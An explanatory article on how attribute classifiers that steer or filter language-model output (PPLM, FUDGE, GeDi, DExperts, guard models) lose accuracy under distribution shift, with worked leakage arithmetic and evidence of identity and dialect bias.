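# How attribute classifiers that control text generation fail when deployment text differs from training text

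## How a classifier controls what a language model writes

Controlled text generation is the task of getting a language model to produce text with a required attribute, such as a non-toxic chatbot reply or a translation in a formal register. Many methods leave the language model unchanged and add an attribute classifier, a second and usually much smaller model that estimates the probability that a text has the attribute. The classifier learns from texts that people have labelled (the training text), such as comments on a news site. In use, it has to classify what the language model writes (the deployment text), which may be quite different. Its error rates can then change, making the control worse even though nobody has changed the system. Statisticians call this difference distribution shift. It arises in ordinary use and is a separate problem from deliberate attempts to evade a classifier.

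A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A sampling program draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Most programs trim or reshape the distribution before the draw. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these procedures, describes the usual ones: top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, and a temperature setting makes the draw more or less random. The probability of a complete text x, written p(x), is the product of its token probabilities.

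Now let y stand for "the text has the wanted attribute". The goal is to sample from p(x | y), the distribution of the model's texts given that they have it. Bayes' rule gives

p(x | y) = p(x) · p(y | x) / p(y), and so p(x | y) ∝ p(x) · p(y | x).

The language model supplies p(x) and the classifier supplies p(y | x). p(y) is the share of the model's output that has the attribute. It is the same for every text and only makes the probabilities add up to one. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, write the identity separately for each prompt because p(x) depends on the prompt. The methods differ in how they sample from the right-hand side or an approximation of it.

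### Filtering complete texts

Filtering means sampling complete texts and keeping those that the classifier accepts. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, used a typical version, with a classifier that they had trained on CivilComments, a collection of comments from an online news platform with human toxicity labels:

1. The language model writes a continuation of the prompt.
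2. The classifier gives the continuation a toxicity score between 0 and 1.
3. If the score is below 0.01, the program returns the text and stops. Otherwise it draws again, up to four draws in all.
4. If none of the four passes, the program returns the one with the lowest score.

The last step guarantees an answer, and the price is that some answers have failed the test. If a single draw passes with probability 0.2, all four fail in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of cases. (Best-of-n, drawing n texts and returning the one with the best score, is the same step without the threshold, and the selection itself shifts the text that the classifier must judge.)

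The filter worked well by the usual measure, the probability that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt is toxic. Welbl and colleagues found that it cut this probability from 0.44 to 0.05 for non-toxic prompts and from 0.87 to 0.31 for toxic prompts. However, they measured toxicity with Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, so they were using one classifier to evaluate another.

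Filtering needs no access to the language model's internals, but it is inefficient when the attribute is rare. Without a cap on the number of draws, the program needs 1/p(y) draws on average, so an attribute found in one text in a thousand takes about a thousand draws. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) give this inefficiency as a reason to intervene earlier, while the model is still writing.

### Steering during writing

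Steering uses the classifier at each token. Let s be the text so far and w a candidate for the next token. Bayes' rule again gives

p(w | s, y) ∝ p(w | s) · p(y | s, w).

The second factor is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute if w comes next. Computing it exactly means summing over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*). Steering methods therefore approximate this factor, often with a classifier that reads unfinished text, which introduces errors.

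This example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. Suppose the text so far is "Your plan is", the desired attribute is non-toxicity, and the model has three candidates for what comes next.

| Next token | Model probability | Classifier: probability of ending non-toxic | Product | After renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiotic | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| flawed | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
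| interesting | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

The products add up to 0.44, and dividing each by 0.44 gives the last column. "Idiotic" drops from the most probable token to the least, but it remains possible. "Flawed" becomes the most probable because the language model originally gave it a higher probability than "interesting".

The methods that established steering date from 2019 to 2023, and their main experiments used versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. These methods are no longer current, but later work still builds on their formulas.

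The earliest of them, PPLM, does not touch the probabilities directly. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, change the model's hidden states, the internal vectors from which it computes the next token. Let H be the stored vectors for the text so far and ΔH a change to them that starts at zero. At each token the program repeats the update

ΔH ← ΔH + η · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g is the gradient of log p(y | H + ΔH),

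three to ten times. Here η is a step size and γ controls how strongly the update normalises the gradient's length. Each step moves the hidden states in the direction that raises the classifier's score. The model then computes new probabilities from the altered states, and the program draws a token. The classifier can be tiny: a list of topic words, or a single layer on top of the hidden states. Dathathri and colleagues found that the update needs a counterweight. Left alone it quickly produces unrealistic text that scores well with the classifier and that the language model itself finds improbable. They therefore penalise distance from the original next-token distribution and also blend the old and new probabilities. So the first of these methods already had to be protected from its classifier's behaviour on strange text.

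FUDGE implements the calculation in the table above. Yang and Klein train a classifier on every prefix of each training text, labelled with the label of the whole text. At each step, the classifier scores the language model's 200 most probable next tokens, and the program multiplies each token's probability by its score and renormalises. In one test, the task was to write the second line of a Shakespearean couplet with the right metre and rhyme, ending a sentence. FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time, while PPLM and unsteered GPT-2 never succeeded.

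Running a classifier on every candidate is slow, and GeDi avoids it by letting a language model do the classifying. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, train a small language model to write in either of two modes, wanted (y) and unwanted (ȳ), depending on a code at the start. If q is the probability that this small model gives to a text, then

p(y | s, w) = p(y) · q(s, w | y) / [p(y) · q(s, w | y) + p(ȳ) · q(s, w | ȳ)].

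GeDi scores the entire vocabulary with two passes through the small model. It raises these scores to a power ω greater than 1, for stronger control, and multiplies them by the large model's probabilities. GeDi took 0.095 seconds to generate each token, compared with 0.060 for the large model alone and 3.116 for PPLM.

Krause and colleagues also argue that the division cancels features of the training domain. A model trained on film reviews assigns higher probability to words like "cinematic" in both modes, so dividing cancels the effect and leaves sentiment. When they tested this on openings of book chapters, human raters found the results book-like and strongly controlled in tone. However, the division cancels only what positive and negative reviews have in common, so a quirk that goes with only one of them remains.

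DExperts takes the contrast further and does without an explicit classifier. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, train one small language model on non-toxic comments (the expert) and another on toxic ones (the anti-expert). With z for the main model's logits and z⁺ and z⁻ for those of the two helpers, the program samples from

softmax(z + α · (z⁺ − z⁻)),

which amounts to multiplying each token's probability by (p⁺/p⁻)^α. The ratio does the classifier's job: a token gains if non-toxic commenters would be likelier to use it. At α = 2 the average worst score among 25 continuations, as measured by Perspective API, fell from 0.527 to 0.314.

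Reward-guided decoding replaces the probability with a reward, a number between 0 and 1 for how much of the attribute a text has. In the version of Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, the formula is

softmax(z + β · ρ),

where ρ holds the reward for each of the k most probable tokens and β sets the strength. This multiplies each probability by e^(βρ). The method is cheap when the main model is large, at about 3% extra cost for a model with 65 billion parameters. High values of β make it very sensitive, though. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, compare their own method with this one at β of 50, 75 and 100. At 50, a difference of 0.1 in reward changes the odds between two tokens by a factor of e⁵, about 148. A scoring error of that size can decide the word.

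### What is in use in 2026

Research on steering continues. Wang and colleagues classify PPLM and reward-augmented decoding as classifier-guided decoding and DExperts as contrastive decoding, and they list newer methods in both groups. One current method, from Yidou-Weng and colleagues, approximates the sum over continuations with a hidden Markov model, a simpler statistical model for which the sum is easy to compute. It cut average toxicity from 0.254 to 0.015 and added 14% to decoding time. Researchers also still use the old methods for comparison. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) includes PPLM among the twelve techniques it evaluates.

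The usual safety classifier in deployed products is now a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *Defensive M2S* (2026) calls such models the dominant paradigm for safety classification, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes external safety classifiers as becoming a standard layer around language models. Both works present their own guard models, so these judgements come from inside the field. Meta's Llama Guard pioneered the approach. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard was trained on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses, according to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that tests 18 guard models. *Bielik Guard* (2026) notes that Qwen3Guard also has a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe.

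A guard model that checks outputs is a filter in the sense above, but when it rejects a text, the system often returns a refusal instead of drawing a new text. Some output filters use the language model's internal activations, either with its words or instead of them. OutGuard, from *Safe responses matter* (2026), trains classifiers on the hidden states of several layers. Each classifier votes "safe" if its score exceeds a threshold, and the system releases the text if more than half vote "safe".

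### How developers measure the classifier

Much of the evidence on these methods concerns toxicity and comes from a few data sources. CivilComments labels comments for toxicity and for whether they mention attributes such as race or religion. The Jigsaw Unintended Bias data, from a competition on the data-science site Kaggle, supplied the two million comments used to train Deng and Raffel's reward model and the comments used to train DExperts. Perspective API was also trained on online comments. It returns a score meant as the probability that readers would find a text toxic, that is, rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion.

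Suppose a test set holds 1,000 comments, 100 of them toxic. The classifier flags 120 comments, and 80 of those are toxic. It has missed 20 toxic comments and wrongly flagged 40 harmless ones.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all texts classified correctly | 940/1,000 = 94% |
| Precision | share of flagged texts that are toxic | 80/120 = 67% |
| Recall | share of toxic texts that the classifier flags | 80/100 = 80% |
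| F1 | 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) | 0.73 |
| False-positive rate | share of harmless texts that the classifier flags | 40/900 = 4.4% |
| False-negative rate | share of toxic texts that the classifier misses | 20/100 = 20% |

Accuracy is the least informative of these measures when toxic text is rare. A program that never flagged anything would score 90% here. Welbl and colleagues' CivilComments classifier reached 96.8% accuracy on its validation set, but we can infer little from that figure about how many toxic comments it missed.

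Calibration is a different property, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. About 70% of the texts that a well-calibrated toxicity classifier scores at 0.7 are toxic. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures miscalibration by grouping texts into bins by score. It is the average absolute difference between a bin's mean score and its actual frequency of toxic texts, with each bin weighted by its number of texts. A filter with a threshold can work despite poor calibration, as long as toxic texts score higher than harmless ones and the threshold is set to separate them. Steering by multiplication is more sensitive to poor calibration because the score itself is a factor in the product.

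Developers measure all these figures on held-out text of the same kind as the training text, usually more comments. However, the identity p(x | y) ∝ p(x) · p(y | x) requires the true p(y | x) for whatever the language model writes, and the program uses the classifier's estimate instead. If the classifier in the worked example had given "idiotic" a score of 0.60, the token would have kept a probability of 0.43, and the procedure would not have detected the mistake. Welbl and colleagues caution that toxicity classifiers such as Perspective API work outside their training domain and intended use when they score a language model's output. Anyone who relies on the control therefore assumes that the classifier is as accurate on the model's output as on its test set.

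## How classifier errors on new text become leakage and over-blocking

Zheng and colleagues state this assumption formally, which makes it easier to see where it fails. They give each prompt h, which can be the entire conversation so far, its own distribution p_h(x) over the model's possible replies. A request for a recipe and a request for an insult lead to very different replies, and one classifier has to handle both.

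Let y = 1 mean that a text is toxic and y = 0 that it is not. Zheng and colleagues assume that one true labelling, p*(y | x), holds for every text, wherever it came from. (It is a probability because readers can disagree about a text.) The target distribution for prompt h is then

p_h*(x | y = 0) ∝ p_h(x) · p*(y = 0 | x).

The developer estimates p* from labelled texts with a distribution of their own, p_D(x), such as Reddit comments or transcripts of talk radio. Training looks for the classifier parameters θ that minimise the average loss, or risk, on those texts:

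R_D(θ) = E[−log p_θ(y | x)], with x drawn from p_D(x) and y from p*(y | x).

The loss is close to zero when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability, and large when it is confident and wrong. The quality of the control for prompt h depends on the same average over different texts:

R_h(θ) = E[−log p_θ(y | x)], with x drawn from p_h(x) and y from p*(y | x).

If the classifier's estimate equals p* everywhere, the filtered output follows exactly the distribution the developer wants. When the estimate differs from p*, the filter can accept toxic texts (leakage) and discard harmless ones (over-blocking).

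### Why low risk in training guarantees little

Write ℓ(x) for the classifier's expected loss on a text x. The gap between the two risks is

R_h(θ) − R_D(θ) = Σ [p_h(x) − p_D(x)] · ℓ(x), summed over all texts x.

R_D weights each text's loss by p_D(x), so training gives little weight to rare texts and none to texts that never occur. Suppose insults in polite, flawless prose make up 0.1% of the training comments but 30% of what the model writes for some prompt, and the classifier gets 60% of them wrong. Those mistakes add 0.06 percentage points to its error rate on the comments and 18 points to its error rate on the model's replies. A test set of 1,000 comments would contain about one such insult, so the developer would be unlikely to notice the problem.

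On text that is absent from training, a classifier's output depends on how it extrapolates, and two classifiers with the same training risk can extrapolate in opposite directions. The risk can also differ greatly between prompts. When Zheng and colleagues tested a classifier trained on CivilComments, its loss was 0.64 on GPT-3's continuations of web sentences and 0.99 on GPT-3's replies to prompts about heated conversations. Always predicting 0.5 would give a loss of 0.69.

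### A bound on the error, and why it rarely certifies a filter

Learning theory does offer a limit on the gap. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier c from some set H, such as all linear classifiers over word counts. Let ε_S(c) be its error rate on the source (here, the training text) and ε_T(c) its error rate on the target (the deployment text). Apart from an allowance for estimating the distance from finite samples, their bound is

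ε_T(c) ≤ ε_S(c) + ½ · d_HΔH + λ.

The classifier's error on deployment text is at most its error on training text, plus a distance between the two kinds of text, plus the lowest combined error that any single classifier in H achieves on both. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of the training texts and some share of the deployment texts. The distance, d_HΔH, is twice the largest difference between these two shares across all pairs.

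The proof is short. Let c* be the classifier with the lowest combined error, so that λ = ε_S(c*) + ε_T(c*).

1. If c is wrong on a deployment text, then either c* is wrong too or the two disagree. So ε_T(c) is at most ε_T(c*) plus their rate of disagreement on deployment text.
2. By the definition of the distance, they disagree on deployment text at most ½ · d_HΔH more often than on training text.
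3. On training text they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most ε_S(c) + ε_S(c*).
4. Adding these up gives the bound.

The bound is valid but usually far too loose to certify a filter, partly because the distance between the two kinds of text can be large. Developers can estimate a lower limit for this distance without toxicity labels by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of text apart. If the best such classifier in H misclassifies 5% of the comments and 5% of the chatbot replies, the distance is at least 2 · (1 − 0.05 − 0.05) = 1.8. Half of that is 0.9, so the bound allows an error rate of at least 90%. Comments and chatbot replies are easy to tell apart by length, layout and politeness, even if none of these affects how well the filter's classifier recognises toxicity. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) point out in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds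 Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that the bound is always vacuous when classifiers in H can separate the two sources perfectly, because it then permits an error rate of 100%.

Estimating the distance from a finite sample makes matters worse. The allowance for this is

4 · √[(2v · ln(2n) + ln(2/δ)) / n],

where n is the number of unlabelled texts from each source, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and v (the VC dimension) measures how flexible the classifiers in H are. Ben-David and colleagues illustrated their theory with reviews from Amazon, using linear classifiers over 1,600 words and word pairs, for which v is 1,601. With 5,000 reviews from each product category and δ = 0.05, the allowance comes to about 9.7, although no error rate can exceed 1. Getting it down to 0.1 would take roughly 100 million texts from each source, and neural classifiers are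 much more flexible than these linear ones. Ben-David and colleagues did not offer their figures as estimates of the true error. What they found was that the estimated distance between two categories correlated well with the loss from training on one and testing on the other. That makes the distance useful for ranking sources of training text, which is a much weaker use than certification.

Estimating λ requires labels for the deployment text, and Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough of them would not need to adapt a source classifier. They assumed λ was negligible for product reviews, since words of praise and complaint mean much the same for books as for kitchenware.

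Later bounds have similar problems. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) lists 25. Of these, 22 contain a term that nobody can estimate without deployment labels, and none of the papers that proposed them computed the full bound. Breitholtz and Johansson computed four bounds for neural networks on two image tasks, handwritten digits and chest X-rays. All four were vacuous until the researchers used part of the training data to set a starting point for the analysis.

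After that change, the tightest bound that needed no deployment labels weighted each training error by p_T(x)/p_S(x), the input's probability in deployment divided by its probability in training. The bound requires every deployment input to have some chance of appearing in training. Breitholtz and Johansson built their tasks so that this held and the largest weight was about 11, and they treated the weights as known. Weights can be much larger for text, because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities. If each token is 10% more probable in deployment than in training, the weight of a 100-token reply is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800.

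Rosenfeld and Garg get a tighter result by bounding the error of one classifier instead of every classifier in H. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with the classifier on source data and disagree with it as much as possible on target data. If the critic cannot produce much disagreement, the classifier's error is probably low. On shifts from 11 image datasets, the version that used the classifier's output scores gave a valid bound in 99% of cases, excluding training methods that make source and target data look alike. The bound was off by 15 percentage points on average, which is a lot for a filter that should be wrong only a few per cent of the time. It also assumes that the critic's disagreement is at least as large as the true increase in error. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) adds that the bound's accuracy depends critically on how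 well one estimates this disagreement.

Some such assumption is unavoidable, because a fixed p*(y | x) is not enough. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) give an example with evenly spaced points on a line. The training data are the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the deployment data are the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. The labelling is fixed, since no point has two labels, and the two sets are close together by the distance above. Yet the best threshold classifier makes no errors in training and is wrong almost everywhere in deployment. They prove that without deployment labels, no algorithm can guarantee success from a fixed labelling and only one of a small distance or a small λ. A small distance and a small λ together are sufficient. Some of the looseness is therefore inherent in the problem.

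Even a tight bound on the error rate would be little help in estimating leakage, because when toxic text is rare, a classifier can miss much of it and still have a low error rate. An evaluation therefore has to measure misses, which cause leakage, separately from false positives, which cause over-blocking.

### From error rates to leakage

Let b be the base rate, the share of the language model's texts that are toxic. Let m be the classifier's false-negative rate and f its false-positive rate. Every text falls into one of four groups.

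| | Accepted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | bm | b(1 − m) |
| Harmless | (1 − b)(1 − f) | (1 − b)f |

Three quantities follow from this table:

- acceptance rate = bm + (1 − b)(1 − f)
- leakage = bm / [bm + (1 − b)(1 − f)]
- share of flags that are correct = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

The last of these is the classifier's precision. Here is how the three behave when one input changes at a time.

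| Situation | b | m | f | Leakage | Acceptance rate | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As on the test set | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.54% | 92.7% | 61% |
| Classifier misses more toxic text | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 3.2% | 95.2% | 41% |
| Toxic text becomes more common | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 6.4% | 62.2% | 95% |
| Classifier flags more harmless text | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.75% | 67.0% | 14% |

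In the second row, the filter has lost most of its value, since leakage would be 5% with no filter. Yet the acceptance rate has gone up, so someone who watched only the number of rejections might conclude that the model's output had improved.

The third row has the highest leakage, and the classifier is exactly as accurate as in the first. It helps to rewrite the formula in terms of odds:

leakage / (1 − leakage) = [b / (1 − b)] · [m / (1 − f)].

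The filter multiplies the odds that a text is toxic by m / (1 − f), which is about 0.10 in both rows. It still removes most of the toxic text, but the unfiltered text contains far more of it. A filter therefore lowers leakage only if m + f is less than 1.

Over-blocking hardly affects leakage. In the last row, the filter rejects 30% of the harmless texts instead of 3%, and leakage is still below 1%. An evaluation that reports only the toxicity of the accepted texts would almost completely miss the over-blocking.

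Drawing again until a text passes does not reduce leakage if the draws are independent and come from the same distribution, because the number of draws does not appear in the leakage formula. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that generating code repeatedly until it passes a set of tests cannot make a "false positive" less likely. A false positive there is a wrong solution that passes, which corresponds to a leaked text here. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same result for mathematical reasoning. For a given rate of checking errors, a solution that passes is more likely to be wrong if it comes from a weaker model, which is another case of the base-rate effect.

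Redrawing can even increase leakage, because base rates differ between prompts. Suppose that 90% of prompts lead to toxic text 1% of the time and the other 10% lead to it 41% of the time, so the overall base rate is still 0.05. With m = 0.10 and f = 0.03 for every prompt, a system that refuses to answer after one rejection has a leakage of 0.54%, as before. A system that redraws until a text passes has a leakage of 0.76%, because it redraws most often on the prompts that produce the most toxic text. The filter of Welbl and colleagues can also leak by returning a rejected text after four failed draws. At a base rate of 0.40, four draws in a row would fail about 2% of the time.

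When toxic text becomes rarer, leakage falls but flags become less reliable. With b at 0.10, a classifier with a recall of 0.90 (m = 0.10) and f = 0.02 that processes 10,000 texts flags 900 of the 1,000 toxic texts and 180 of the 9,000 harmless ones, so 83% of its flags are correct. With b at 0.005, it flags 45 of the 50 toxic texts and 199 of the 9,950 harmless ones, so only 18% are correct. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* describes a similar problem with a medical test that detects 90% of cases and clears 80% of healthy people. A positive result is right 82% of the time where half the population has the condition, but 19% of the time where one person in twenty has it. Precision measured on a test set with many toxic examples can therefore badly overstate how often a text filter's flags are correct in use.

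### Covariate, base-rate and definition shift

Several kinds of change can alter b, m and f. In ordinary shift, texts and standards change for reasons unrelated to the classifier, while in deliberate evasion someone searches for texts that the classifier misclassifies.

Covariate shift means the texts change while the correct label of any given text stays the same. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an internet forum where toxic posts tend to contain grammatical mistakes and civil posts do not. A classifier trained on the forum can use bad grammar as a sign of toxicity. If the language model always writes correct grammar, its toxic replies get through and m rises, even though an insult is as toxic as it was on the forum.

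Base-rate shift is a change in b, the share of texts with the attribute. A customer-service chatbot might find a new audience that uses it to write villains' dialogue, and b could go from 0.05 to 0.40. Developers also create this shift. In two of their experiments, Zheng and colleagues resampled the training comments so that toxic and harmless ones were equally common, which is rarely true in use. The common assumption that m and f stay constant when only the base rate changes holds only if the true condition alone affects the result, as *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve for the joint assessment* warns for medical tests. A villain's threats probably differ in wording from a rude customer-service reply, so a real change of audience is likely to change b, m and f at once.

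Definition shift means the correct label for the same text changes because the policy, the annotators or the context changed. Suppose a company moves its chatbot from an adult forum to a homework service for children and starts counting mild swearing as toxic. If 3% of replies contain mild swearing and nothing worse, b rises from 0.05 to 0.08 even though the replies are identical.

The fixed-labelling assumption of Zheng and colleagues excludes definition shift, because p*(y | x) is the same for every prompt and for the training text, but it allows covariate shift. It also allows base-rate shift caused by a change in the texts, since different prompts can lead to different shares of toxic replies under the same labelling. When readers disagree about a text, however, resampling by label changes p*(y | x) too, even if no reader has changed their mind. For example, suppose 20% of readers call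 a comment toxic, in a collection where 10% of all labels are "toxic". If the developer resamples the labelled examples until half are toxic, the probability that this comment carries a toxic label rises from 20% to 69%.

Definition shift is also the hardest of these changes to notice. In the homework example, suppose the classifier started with m = 0.10 and f = 0.03 and still accepts 97% of the replies with mild swearing. Its overall acceptance rate is still 92.7%, but leakage has risen from 0.54% to 3.7%. The texts and their scores have not changed, so the developer can find the problem only by labelling some replies under the new policy.

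## Features that predict the attribute only in the training text

In Zheng and colleagues' forum example, bad grammar is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training text but not in the deployment text. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), gives weight to any feature that lowers the average training loss, whether the feature makes a text toxic or just appears alongside toxicity in the training text.

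A small example with invented numbers shows how far this can go. Suppose half of the training comments are toxic and the classifier has two clues about each one. The first is the comment's meaning, as far as the classifier can work it out, and it agrees with the label 75% of the time. The second is a surface feature such as bad grammar, and it agrees with the label 95% of the time. Given the label, the two clues are independent. Bayes' rule then says that their log-odds add up, so the classifier with the lowest training loss gives each clue the logarithm of its odds of being right:

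- weight of meaning = ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10
- weight of the surface feature = ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94

A clue counts as positive if it points to toxicity and negative if it points the other way. When the surface feature and the meaning conflict, their sum always has the sign of the surface feature, so the meaning affects only how confident the classifier is.

Suppose that in deployment the surface feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time, because the chatbot's insults are polished and its friendly replies are full of slang.

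| Meaning | Surface feature | Classifier | Confidence | Share in training | Share in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 98% | 71.25% | 7.5% |
| wrong | right | right | 86% | 23.75% | 2.5% |
| right | wrong | wrong | 86% | 3.75% | 67.5% |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 98% | 1.25% | 22.5% |

The classifier that uses both clues is 95% accurate in training and 10% accurate in deployment. One that used meaning alone would be 75% accurate in both, but training by empirical risk minimization (ERM) produces the first because its training loss is lower, at 0.17 compared with 0.56.

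A classifier can do much worse than chance on new text. In this extreme case of complete reversal, its false-negative and false-positive rates are both 0.90, so a filter built on it accepts 90% of toxic replies and only 10% of non-toxic ones. This multiplies the odds that a reply is toxic by 9. If 5% of the chatbot's replies are toxic, 32% of the accepted ones will be.

### Identity terms, dialect and profanity

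The best-documented spurious features in toxicity data are words that name a group of people. Dixon, Li and colleagues showed in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018) how imbalances in training data can bias classifiers of comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. If "gay" appeared in 2% of toxic comments and 0.4% of harmless ones (again invented figures), its presence would multiply the odds of toxicity by five, regardless of the rest of the comment. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues describe in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2019) toxicity classifiers that predicted that "Some people are gay" is toxic and "Some people are straight" is not.

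Dixon and colleagues measured the bias with a test set of synthetic sentences, which let a tester change only the identity term but don't resemble what people write. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) therefore added 450,000 real comments annotated with the identities they mention. It also proposed metrics that need no threshold, since the choice of threshold can drastically change how biased a classifier appears. Such a metric can measure how often a harmless comment about a group scores higher than a toxic comment that mentions no group.

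Dialect causes a similar problem. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that models trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African-American English offensive as other tweets. The annotators were part of the cause, since they were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told which dialect it was in. Held-out tweets carry labels from the same kind of annotator, so tests count a classifier as correct when it reproduces the annotators' mistakes.

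Evidence on profanity is more mixed. In 2021, Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck, a suite of short test cases for hate-speech classifiers, and ran it on two fine-tuned models and two commercial services. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, report that all four handled harmless swearing, such as "That's a great fucking idea", almost perfectly, but were only about 18% to 40% accurate on harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the training data contained plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly slurs. If so, a strong word is a spurious feature only when the training text lacks harmless examples of it.

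### What a biased classifier does to the text it steers

These studies, from 2018 to 2021, tested classifiers on text from people or templates. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) measured what happens when such classifiers control a generator. They applied four methods to GPT-2, all using the CivilComments data: PPLM, GeDi, a filter that returned the least toxic of ten texts, and further training on non-toxic comments.

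Their first measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. Detoxification should raise perplexity on toxic text and leave it unchanged on other text. But PPLM multiplied it by 2.1 on harmless tweets in what Xu and colleagues call White-Aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Some of the increase in both groups probably came from the move from comments to tweets.

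The dialect comparison was better controlled, because each harmless tweet in White-Aligned English had an equivalent in African-American English. Unmodified GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American versions. With GeDi at strong settings, the ratio approached 400. GeDi's exponent ω makes small biases grow quickly. A token with half the score of its rivals is penalized relative to them by a factor of 2 at ω = 1 and by a factor of 32 at ω = 5.

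Xu and colleagues then took the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 in each dialect, and had the models continue them. Crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from unmodified GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but text quality was consistently lower on African-American English prompts. The largest drop was in how well the text stayed on topic. On that measure, workers preferred GeDi only half as often as they did on White-Aligned English prompts. In one example, PPLM continued the African-American English version of a prompt about the writer confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman with "in heaven" and a remark about being from Michigan.

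Xu and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations in the toxicity data. They infer the cause from earlier work on the datasets and did not repeat the experiment with classifiers trained on corrected data. Still, the effect appeared with four quite different methods and grew as they strengthened the control, as one would expect if the data were the cause.

### The same biases in current classifiers

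Newer models have replaced the classifiers of 2021 but may have the same biases. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three guard models on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each model flagged, grouped by whom the sentence mentioned.

| Guard model | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
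|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages on sentences that at least one of four simpler filters had already flagged, so they are not false-positive rates. Sentences about different groups can also differ in subject. Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of mentions of Central Americans, for example, but a plain list of sexual vocabulary flagged 99.3% of them, so the region is unlikely to be the main reason. Two annotators judged a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those the guard models flagged. However, they were judging whether to remove the text from a training corpus, and someone could want to keep a sentence there without wanting a chatbot to say it.

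*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) avoids the problem of differing subjects by filling each of 421 HateCheck sentence templates with seven different groups. When four current language models classified the results, most of the apparent differences in false positives between groups disappeared. In the full suite, one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, had flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On identical templates, its excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8). Eight of its 13 false positives about Black people were reclaimed slurs, which the suite contains only for some groups. The models still had trouble with reclaimed slurs, but they mostly did not flag a harmless sentence just because it named a particular group.

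Language models used as moderators can flag harmless text. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for such models, includes a harmless sentence about the relief of coming out to one's parents. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged it, but Gemma-2-9B, a model of similar size, did not.

Offensive words explain only some of the remaining over-blocking. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) asked GPT-4o whether harmless comments with and without offensive terms were toxic. The false-positive rate was lower for comments without such terms, but they still accounted for roughly half of all false positives. Correcting only for swear words would leave those errors in place.

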